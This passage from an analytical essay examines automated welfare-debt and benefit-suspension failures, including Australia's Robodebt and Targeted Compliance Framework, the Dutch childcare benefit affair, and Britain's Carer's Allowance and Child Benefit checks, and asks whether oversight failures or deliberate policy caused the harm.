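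Less than two weeks later, a draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. In the Commission's view, nobody closely involved could have believed that the scheme had changed so much in the meantime, since the number of reviews was still 866,857 and the expected savings had barely moved. The legal warning had gone from the lawyers to senior officials, then to another department and, in a weaker form, to ministers, but it was left out of the draft for Cabinet.

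### The press, the Ombudsman and the consultants

The online system went fully live in September 2016, and the agency was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Staff had not properly evaluated the pilots. The software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because two versions of an employer's name did not match.

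Compliance officers also struggled with the system, and managers told them to send callers back to the website. Nothing frontline staff reported during those months led the agency to drop averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff and a process for managers to respond to their feedback.

By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services and explained how averaging produced false figures. The minister responsible for the agency had therefore been told of the fault by a source outside the public service. The Commission's overview says the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start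 of 2017, when its cruelty and probable illegality became apparent. Instead, ministers attacked the critics in the media.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the agency suspended the online system in January 2017 to improve the experience of recipients, and restarted it after April. The agency fixed parts of the website but kept the averaging. The suspension shows that the agency could halt the process within weeks when it wanted to.

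The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in the same month. At a meeting on 16 January, Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. Under pressure, a lawyer in her department wrote new advice that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case to support it. The department gave the Ombudsman the new advice first. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 document and claimed that the delivery agency had since changed the scheme by giving people a chance to correct the tax data, although the plan had included that chance from the beginning.

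The Ombudsman now held both documents but decided not to publicly question the legality of averaging. In April 2017 the office criticised the system's usability, transparency and planning (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017), but it accepted the debts themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's later *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* justifies this on the grounds that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the agency, meaning the tax data.

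The $6,630 debt in the example is also accurate by that test, because the software had only the yearly total. The Ombudsman had checked whether the calculation followed from the data, but the Act required data on each fortnight, which the agency had stopped collecting. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The agency also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in 2017. One of its partners, Shane West, told the Commission that his team had found many flaws and drafted a 70-page report, according to Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*. The agency then told PwC it no longer needed the report. Since the agency never formally received it, its criticism reached only the officials who had dealt with PwC.

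### Rulings that changed one case at a time

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The agency's rules required it to refer rulings that raised a significant legal point to the policy department, which could decide whether to appeal to a higher tier.

A losing party would ordinarily appeal or change its method, but the agency did neither. Staff recalculated the debt of the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won.

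In mid-2018 the agency finally referred one ruling to the policy department. The tribunal member who made it had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm sent a draft stating that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

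That year, the head of the delivery agency also raised concerns with the agency's chief counsel about whether the scheme was lawful, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Ombudsman asked about averaging again, and agency staff persuaded the Ombudsman's office to leave legality out of its 2019 report.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court, where the agency could no longer limit the question to one debt. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove that the applicant owed anything. The agency used other evidence to reduce her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady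 income over the same period.

The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, much as the policy department's lawyers had advised five years earlier. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the agency would no longer rely on averaging alone.

### What each number counts

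After the agency stopped raising new debts, it still had to work out which old ones were false. Its system had no reliable record of which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to go through files by hand, according to the Ombudsman's findings in InnovationAus' *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*. Meanwhile, the agency went on collecting some debts that it had already admitted might be legally unsound. A single database field recording how the software had calculated each debt would have prevented much of this.

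Recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly kept. The government promised refunds and settled in November, on the day set for trial. The settlement included $112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare*. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients appealed, and the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. A court has since approved that settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (June 2026).

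About 125,000 people are to receive compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The litigation funder has taken a dispute over its share to an appeals court, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). The government's largest count of victims, more than 500,000, comes from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

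These numbers are easy to confuse, because some count discrepancies, some count debts and some count people who had already paid.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Discrepancies the agency first planned to review; not debts | Tasmanian Times |
| 381,000 people | Those who received refunds | Tasmanian Times |
| $746 million | Money they had paid and got back | Tasmanian Times |
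| $1.751 billion | Debts the government wrote off, probably including those already paid | Tasmanian Times |
| $112 million | Compensation in the 2020 settlement, on top of refunds | TRT World |
| $475 million | Further compensation; up to $548 million with legal and administration costs | TRT World |

TRT World also writes that the government "recovered" $1.76 billion. That is almost certainly the amount it demanded, since it refunded less than half as much. The widely reported total cost of $2.4 billion probably comes from adding the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts, the $112 million and the $548 million, which gives $2.411 billion. If so, it reflects the same confusion, and about $1 billion of the "cost" is money that people never paid and that the government had no right to demand.

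### A broken link, or a policy carried out as designed?

*Robodebt*, an article published by the Australian Greens, a political party, reports that when the hearings began, the former heads of the two departments blamed poor communication between two very large organisations, and that the Commission did not believe them. Their explanation was close to the separation claim.

The dates support the Commission's account. The lawyers identified the legal problem in November 2014. Senior officials in both departments knew of it by late January 2015, and in February the minister signed a brief that mentioned the need for new legislation. The scheme ran for more than four years after that, which suggests that the main cause was the policy or its incentives rather than the separation of oversight from technical controls. A lawyer could find the fault in a one-page description of the method, without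 access to the code.

Separation does explain why the people outside that group failed to stop the scheme. Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging. Tribunal members could cancel only the debts that came before them, and recipients could see only a total. In several of these cases, though, officials had created the separation themselves. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the policy department in 2015, that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people whom Holmes had referred, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the delivery agency when the scheme began. That finding does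 not settle how well each of them understood the scheme.

Deliberate concealment calls for a different remedy from ignorance. Giving reviewers a way to reach the programmers would probably have fixed the rule that omitted the travel exception in the earlier example, but it would not have helped against a manager who had read the legal objection and removed it from the brief. The Commission recommended requiring that legal advice accompany proposals to Cabinet, which might have helped in that case.

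The Commission put some of the blame on automation. Removing "the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This is a convincing explanation of the scale of the harm. Officers phoning employers could never have produced 20,000 notices a week, and some of them would have noticed that a person had been out of work.

But the scheme's history shows that putting people back is not enough. It began in 2015 with a version that Services Australia, the delivery agency's successor, calls the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Staff handled those cases, and they too relied on the yearly tax total when a recipient did not respond. After the online system failed, the agency brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, yet averaging continued until 2019. The Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that people following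 these procedures could have made the same miscalculations, only more slowly and perhaps with more room for argument. Before 2015, officers protected recipients because they had a duty to find out what had happened in each fortnight, and they would have protected very few if they had only had to approve the average.

Carney, whose earlier article helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, accepts in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the accountability reforms since the inquiry protect individuals better and may reduce harm across whole systems, though nobody has tested this yet. But he thinks they do little about the more powerful structural sources of harm, and he argues for broader measures.

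Much of the Commission's own evidence supports him. Holmes described a public service under intense pressure to find savings, and ministers who encouraged the public to see welfare recipients as cheats although fraud was minuscule. She also doubted that any reform would last without the will of the government of the day. These pressures affected both departments, including people who understood the law. They explain why the agency kept averaging after its own analysis, the press, the tribunal and an outside law firm had all given it reasons to stop. It could do so to several hundred thousand people because the officer had been removed.

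On this evidence, Robodebt was mainly an unlawful policy that senior officials kept going, and the break between oversight and controls made it larger and harder to challenge. Carney's argument is stronger if we suppose the officials had been honest. The policy department originally advised that the government would need to change the law, and a government with enough votes could have tried. Parliament would have had to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier. The Commission thought such a bill would have met strong opposition. If it had passed, the software would have matched the statute exactly, and the woman in the example would still have been asked to pay $6,630.

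## Dutch and British inquiries into warnings that agencies already held

Robodebt removed the officer who used to check each case, but officers remained involved in three European failures. Dutch officials manually reviewed childcare benefit applications that a risk score had selected. British staff received alerts about carers who might be earning too much, and British tax officials, not software, suspended families' Child Benefit. The agencies all held information that should have made them stop or look again, but the harm continued for weeks in one case and for years in the others.

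### A score without reasons

Dutch childcare benefit covers much of what working parents pay for registered childcare. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority, pays it in monthly advances based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours. Toeslagen works out the correct amount after the year ends, so small corrections are normal.

From 2013, Toeslagen scored each application with a "risk classification model" trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. An officer manually checked the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officer received no information about why a score was high.

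An officer who isn't told why the model flagged a claim can't tell whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or something unrelated to the claim. She may clear that parent, but she can't report that the model is relying on the wrong facts.

Nationality was one of those facts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the country could claim the benefit, so nationality did not determine entitlement. The authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that Toeslagen had kept records of people's second nationalities that it should have deleted, and had searched by nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Deleting the nationality field would not necessarily have removed the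 effect, because income or family size can act as a proxy for nationality. Amsterdam later tried to design its own welfare model to avoid this kind of bias.

### How a missing receipt became a full year's debt

A high score led only to a check. The worst damage came from the recovery rule applied afterwards. Parents had to prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own share. If they could not account for all of it, Toeslagen decided they had no right to any benefit for that year and demanded every advance back.

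Suppose a parent's childcare costs €14,000 a year. The benefit covers €12,000 and she pays the other €2,000, but her records prove only €1,900 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule she must repay €12,000. If the benefit instead follows the costs that she can prove, the calculation is:

€13,900 × (12,000 ÷ 14,000) = €11,914

She would then owe €86. The officer would find the same €100 missing whether she owed €86 or €12,000. An officer who thought €12,000 absurd could do little about it, because the agency and the highest court for benefit disputes both read the law as requiring it.

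Many families got into trouble for reasons unrelated to the risk score, so telling officers the reasons behind the scores would not have helped them. After a widely publicised fraud, the tax authority set up a team in 2013 to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries. When the team suspected an agency, it also suspected the agency's customers. In 2014 Toeslagen stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

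### The Palmen memo and the courts

In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled against Toeslagen in one of the Eindhoven cases. A few days later Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the agency, concluded in an internal memo that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly towards these parents and advised it to compensate them.

Her managers did not take the advice. Palmen could explain what the ruling meant, but she had no power to order a payment or withdraw a demand. She later told a parliamentary committee that managers had sidelined her. The memo became public only in 2020. (Palmen herself became the minister in charge of compensating the families in December 2024.)

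The agency received another warning in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman published a report on the same families and also recommended compensation. In November 2019, an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, described the agency's treatment of the families as institutional bias. The government agreed to pay them only after this finding, which came more than two and a half years after Palmen had told the agency what was wrong and proposed a remedy.

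Unlike Palmen, the Council of State could bind the agency, which had to apply the court's reading of the law to everyone. For years the court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. On 23 October 2019 it reinterpreted the existing law and held that a parent could keep benefit in proportion to the costs she had paid, and that the agency had to weigh the consequences for her before demanding money back. In a 2021 review of its own record, the court accepted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

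This does not fit well with the claim that these systems fail because human oversight is cut off from technical controls. The judges could see the rule, heard parents argue against it, and had the authority to end it without needing access to any software.

The Dutch parliamentary report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, officials, the administrative courts and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), from a fuller parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services, again faulted all three branches of the state and warned that similar injustices could happen again.

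Nearly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, with more for those who can show greater losses. Under the 2025 plans, the compensation work would continue into 2027, so many families began 2026 without a final settlement.

### Carer's Allowance and the unread alerts

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week, and a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earns £196.01 loses her entitlement to the whole £83.30. If she earns that much every week for a year and the payments continue, she owes £4,331.60 after earning 52 pence over the limit.

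*Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) investigated how overpayment debts arose. Liz Sayce, a disability policy expert, led the review at the request of the minister responsible for the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit. From 2019 to 2024, the department detected earnings-related overpayments to one in five claimants who combined caring with paid work. In February 2025, about 86,900 people still owed money because of these overpayments.

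The department had the data to catch most of these overpayments early. British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority every time they pay them. In autumn 2018 the department introduced a system that compares these reports with its list of carers and produces an alert when someone appears to earn more than the limit. The department's most senior official told MPs in 2019 that the system would "give that alert straight away".

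An alert did not prove an overpayment, because the carer might have work expenses that brought her earnings under the limit, or she might already have reported the change. The software discarded some alerts and put the rest in a queue for staff. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, staff processed only about half of them. In 2022–23 they investigated 50,000 cases and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, or 25%.

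The department had chosen to leave the other half of the alerts unread. Its fraud and debt staff had justified the system to the Treasury as a way to save money, and processing 50% of the alerts was enough to meet its savings target. Sayce notes that Carer's Allowance policy staff had little part in this plan, which did not consider the effect on carers. The department had also left cases unchecked before. Between 2016 and 2018, an earlier matching exercise found about 3,220 cases a month worth investigating, and managers asked the team to look at 380.

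### How the debts grew

An algorithm ranked the alerts so that staff would see the most valuable ones first. It used only the type of alert and how often the carer's employer paid her, not how far she was over the limit. Staff had to take whichever case the software gave them next, so they could not deal with similar cases in batches.

An alert expired after 187 days, but each new alert about the same person restarted that period. A carer paid monthly could therefore trigger an alert every month and remain in the queue without ever reaching the top. Sayce heard of one alert that had stayed in the queue for more than five years.

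When a caseworker finally opened a case, she reviewed the carer's earnings as far back as 2019. If the department had checked after four weeks, the carer who was a penny over would have owed £333.20. Each further year added more than £4,000 at the 2025–26 rate. In 2023–24 the department identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000 each. It often added a £50 penalty for negligence, and in 2024–25 carers received 46% of all such penalties.

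The ranking does not seem to have worked even for the department's own purpose. In 2024–25 staff processed 76% of the alerts. If they had previously been reading the best half, the extra ones should have produced fewer overpayments each, but the share that led to an overpayment stayed about the same. With a hit rate of 25%:

50 alerts read → 12.5 overpayments

76 alerts read → 19 overpayments

The extra 26 alerts yielded 6.5 overpayments, again 25%, so the unread alerts were probably about as useful as those staff had read. The comparison is between different years and doesn't measure the size of the debts, so it is only a rough test of the ranking.

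Before it relied on these alerts, the department periodically asked carers to confirm their details, which kept debts from building up over years. It replaced those reviews with cheaper methods. Many carers heard that the department could see their earnings, so they reasonably took its silence to mean that all was well.

### Correct data and a wrong rule

Some British newspapers compared the affair to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. Sayce rejects the comparison because she found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong. The fault lay partly in the rule that staff applied to those data.

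Regulations allowed the department to average a carer's fluctuating pay, but its guidance was so restrictive that staff said they almost never did. Averaging, which created false debts in Robodebt, would often have prevented them here. A carer who earns £150 one week and £230 the next averages £190, which is under the limit. If the department assesses each week separately, she exceeds the limit 26 times a year and owes £2,165.80.

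Sayce blamed guidance that the Department for Work and Pensions issued in 2020. In the government's reply, *Govt. Response to the IR Carers Allowance*, the department accepts that its guidance did not accurately reflect the law between 2015 and summer 2025. This complicates the case for reading every alert, because prompt checks would have kept real overpayments small, but staff following the guidance would also have told more people that they owed money when they may not have.

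Ministers accepted 38 of the 40 recommendations, and tens of thousands of carers are expected to have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded, according to Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts*. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, though, a minister said the problem "doesn't affect many cases". Both statements could be true, because about 900,000 people received the benefit in 2023–24. The government's reassessment, scheduled to begin in 2026, covers overpayments from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, according to the department's *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments*.

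Refunds may not make up for everything carers lost. About 70% of people on Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, or a similar payment. Universal Credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so someone who was overpaid Carer's Allowance was probably underpaid Universal Credit, and the state may have lost little or nothing. But the two computer systems don't share data, and the department left it to carers to ask for the arrears. A carer who didn't know to ask could repay the whole debt and never receive them.

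Sayce attributes the failure to teams working in isolation and to a lack of attention from senior officials and ministers. The fraud staff who planned the alerts indeed hardly worked with the policy staff who understood the benefit. But MPs and the national auditor both published reports on the overpayments in 2019, and the department assured MPs that it had given the alert system enough staff, so people with the authority to fund more checks knew of the problem. They could meet their savings target with half the alerts, which explains the following years better than a lack of information does.

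### Child Benefit and the flights home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom, but they may not have to confirm this again until the child turns 16. HMRC therefore wanted to find people who had moved abroad without telling it.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match its claimants against records of international flights. These records came mainly from data airlines collected before departure, so they included people who cancelled or missed their flights. They did not cover ferries, trains or the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. Somebody who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could appear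 never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC not to rely on the data alone to decide where someone lived.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked PAYE, HMRC's payroll system, for signs that each claimant still had a job in the country. If they found any, they left the claimant's payments alone. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for proof of residence.

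HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers instead. Reading payroll records takes judgement because a company director, for example, can appear on a British payroll while living abroad. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided that the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

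Two other changes made things worse. For trips to most European countries, HMRC now sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested. The Home Office's search also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the search more likely to flag parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born.

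HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. It became aware of a problem around mid-October, when calls rose and MPs and the press took up the complaints. HMRC opened the most new enquiries, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October. At the end of that month it stopped opening them, restored a simpler payroll check and let people confirm by telephone that they still lived in the country.

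### How many suspensions were wrong

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, were not, according to Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive. About three in five suspensions had therefore affected people entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, the share was 90% (744 of 826).

The National Audit Office's comparison, which uses figures from April 2026, suggests that the missing check does not explain all of this.

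| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The late check cleared 5,327 people. If staff had made it first, they would have kept their payments, but about 9,000 other eligible claimants would still have lost theirs. Precision would have risen from 39% to about 50%. The pilot included the check and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people.

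The decision to suspend first and ask afterwards therefore did more damage than the loss of the check. It was also deliberate. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that listed "prompting customers to contact us" among the advantages of stopping the money first. HMRC used the loss of income to shift the burden of proof onto families. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added sea and rail journeys, and gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

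The later outcomes fit this reading. HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases by 27 July, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. A flag is still wrong about half the time, but a claimant who answers the first letter no longer loses payments while HMRC checks.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

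Child Benefit is a better example than the Dutch affair or Carer's Allowance of oversight being separated from technical controls, though the separation was between working-level staff and senior managers. The staff at the workshop could see the process and change it. But HMRC had not made any senior official responsible for the exercise, so nobody at that level had to approve the change or assess its risks. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC used the results, and HMRC did not tell it about the change. Once senior managers learned of the harm, they changed the process within two to four weeks.

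### What each inquiry could establish

The Dutch parliamentary committees could question ministers and officials under oath, and they examined parliament and the courts as well as the agency. This scope was appropriate because all of them had contributed to the failure. But the same recovery rule harmed both the families flagged by the score and those pursued by the fraud team, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the software.

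Sayce had a narrower task, which covered overpayments linked to earnings but not the wider design of the benefit. The Centre for Care (2025), a British research centre, welcomed her report but called its scope "tightly defined". Internal auditors had written four reports on the problem since 2016, but the department could produce only two of them. She obtained the others through the National Audit Office.

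Her main conclusion is that unclear rules, not widespread mistakes by carers, caused the overpayments. The evidence that the rules were unclear is strong, and the government has largely conceded the point about averaging. It is much less certain how many debts this explains, because the department could not tell her how many arose from fluctuating pay or disputed expenses and how many from people who had started a job and not reported it. She also acknowledges that she heard more from carers who had suffered than from those for whom the system had worked. The reassessment might provide the missing numbers if the department records the cause of each debt.

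The National Audit Office had the best figures of the three, although they came from HMRC's own records and were unaudited. It relied largely on HMRC's statements and an internal audit for the reasons behind decisions. The explanation for the missing payroll check changed over time. An early ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* described the check as "inadvertently omitted". In January 2026, a Treasury minister wrote in *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026) that HMRC had removed it to streamline the process. The National Audit Office then reported that staffing had been the main reason. The last two explanations are compatible with each other, but neither is consistent with an accidental omission.

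### What hindsight may distort

The count of wrong suspensions depended heavily on its timing. HMRC cleared eligible people first, because they tended to reply and their cases were easier to settle. At the end of December 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by February 41% were. HMRC also made recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In January 2026, HMRC reported that it had reinstated about 17,000 claims, the number in the headline of Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. That would have been 71% of the total, but the corrected figure is about 61%. Even this may be slightly too high, because telephone confirmation made it easier for ineligible people to pass.

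The pilot's recorded accuracy also changed. The early ministerial answer counted 933 eligible people among the 3,656, so nearly three-quarters of the suspensions appeared correct. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411, which lowers that share to 61%. A fair judgment of the decision to suspend first depends on which figure officials had at the time.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Three out of four Carer's Allowance alerts that staff investigated revealed no overpayment, so a single unread alert was weak evidence of a problem. The number of alerts that went unread year after year was a stronger warning, and managers could see it without reading any alerts. Palmen's memo is less open to this objection because in it she applied a recent court ruling to a known group of families and told the agency what to do.

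One way to allow for hindsight is to judge a decision only by what people knew when they made it. By May 2025, HMRC had the pilot's results, in which the payroll check had cleared 527 of 4,183 matches. From that rate, the people at the workshop could have calculated that a rollout of 23,794 matches without the check would wrongly suspend payments to about 3,000 families. They could not have known the actual number would be 5,327, which was higher partly because the later check was more lenient.

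## Ombudsman investigations of two Australian systems in use

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had accepted Robodebt's debts in 2017, was much more critical of two later systems. The first, which he reported on in August 2025, cancels unemployment payments. Parliament had told officials to use their judgement, but the software gave them no point at which to do this. The second, covered in his report of 26 October 2026, decides how much home care the government will fund for an older person. The rules for that system prohibited officials from using their judgement.

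### How a job seeker loses a payment

Australians on unemployment payments must usually agree to a job plan, apply for work and attend appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a system of escalating penalties that runs mostly on software. A contracted employment services provider sets most people's tasks and decides whether someone had a valid reason for missing one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the harsher steps, which Services Australia handles.

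| Step | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First failure without a valid reason | One demerit, and a move from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone | Provider |
| Third demerit | An interview about whether the tasks suit the person | Provider |
| Fifth demerit | A further assessment; someone capable of meeting the requirements enters the Penalty Zone, and anyone else returns to the Green Zone | Services Australia |
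| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
| Second failure there | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Third failure there | Cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application | Services Australia |

Cancellation therefore takes about eight failures, or fewer if the person misses a job interview, because that can bring the next assessment forward. Three months without a failure returns a person from the Penalty Zone to the Green Zone. But someone who has served out a cancellation returns to the start of the Penalty Zone, where three more failures would lead to another cancellation.

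In 2025 the payment was between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight for most people, so losing it for four weeks cost them about $1,430 to $1,670. The Ombudsman cites research that put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight.

### One word in the Act

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act provided that an official "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if she had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether losing the payment was an appropriate response to what the person had done. For example, someone who misses a morning appointment without an excuse but turns up that afternoon has still failed to comply, but cancelling her payment may be out of proportion.

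The software kept working as it had since 2018. An official at Services Australia considered the person's excuse and recorded the result. If the official rejected the excuse, the software cancelled the payment as soon as she entered the failure, so she could not record it and then decide against cancelling.

Officials did not consider the second question either, because neither agency had changed its guidance or procedures for these decisions. They would probably have made the same unlawful decisions if they had followed the same instructions on paper. The software made the omission harder to notice, because a single entry both recorded the failure and ended the payment.

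The Ombudsman found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, were unlawful. One trade report gives the number as 9,642, which looks like 964 with a footnote mark attached. The timeline in the Ombudsman's report also has 964. After the government had paused these cancellations, another 45 people lost payments under a different section, 42AM, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a notice telling them to.

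### Two teams and two agencies

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) was responsible for the policy and maintained the software. Services Australia's officials had the legal power to decide on penalties and entered their decisions in DEWR's system, but the people who could change the system's screen worked at DEWR.

Within DEWR, the policy team knew how the automation worked and assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment did too. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what "may" would require, and did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations. They told the Ombudsman that they had not designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

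DEWR's policy staff left the system alone because they thought the amendment would only bring the Act into line with existing practice. Services Australia already restored payments quickly when it accepted an excuse soon after a cancellation, though the old wording gave that practice little support. But Parliament passed a much broader discretion than that purpose needed, and officials have to apply the Act as written.

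Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on this and other questions as "critically important". After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR repeated by email that processes would not change and noted that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised nothing further, and the bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself about the change. The Ombudsman partly blames haste, because the change was a small part of a large bill that officials were rushing to prepare.

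These facts fit the separation claim better than Robodebt does, because the Ombudsman reports no concealment. The policy staff, the lawyers and the delivery agency each held part of the relevant knowledge. They did talk to each other, and someone asked the right question, but DEWR answered by explaining what it intended instead of comparing the new wording with the software.

### Why the checks passed

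DEWR tested its software against the business rules before each release. Nobody had changed those rules in 2022, so the code still matched them. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests ever compared the system with the Act. DEWR also reviewed demerits, trained decision-makers and examined how providers recorded failures. In this work, DEWR focused mostly on the content of individual decisions and assumed the software was correct.

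Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that legislation did not support. But the agency believed that legislation supported automatic cancellation, so the 964 decisions would have looked correct to the checkers. A second team investigated cases in which someone had suffered a serious adverse outcome. The Ombudsman thinks this team would probably have missed the fault too, because it looked for signs of poor administration and these cases appeared to follow the rules.

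The agencies also had a written agreement on what Services Australia would report about its use of penalties. Under it, Services Australia had to provide only "case studies", when required.

All these checks relied on the same mistaken assumption that had caused the fault. Finding the fault required someone to read the amended section afresh and then check what the software did. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else.

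### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the problem. It received a draft in March 2024. Its Secretary, the official who heads the department, paused the cancellations on 4 July, and the final advice arrived in September.

The 964 cancellations took place over about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month. If they were evenly spread, about 350 people lost their payments after the first warning, and more than 100 of them after the draft advice. The Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he thought it knew enough by March 2024 to act without delay.

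A pause would have cost the government little, which makes waiting for certainty harder to defend. At 36 cancellations a month, each costing one person four weeks' payment, the cost would have been about $55,000 a month. This estimate ignores any effect a pause might have had on other people's willingness to attend appointments, but DEWR made no public announcement, so few would have known about it.

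The separation of human oversight from technical controls explains the first 17 months quite well, but it explains the next ten poorly because DEWR had the information and its Secretary had the authority to stop, as the July pause showed. The record doesn't establish when the Secretary personally learned of the risk, so slow reporting inside the department could still explain part of the delay.

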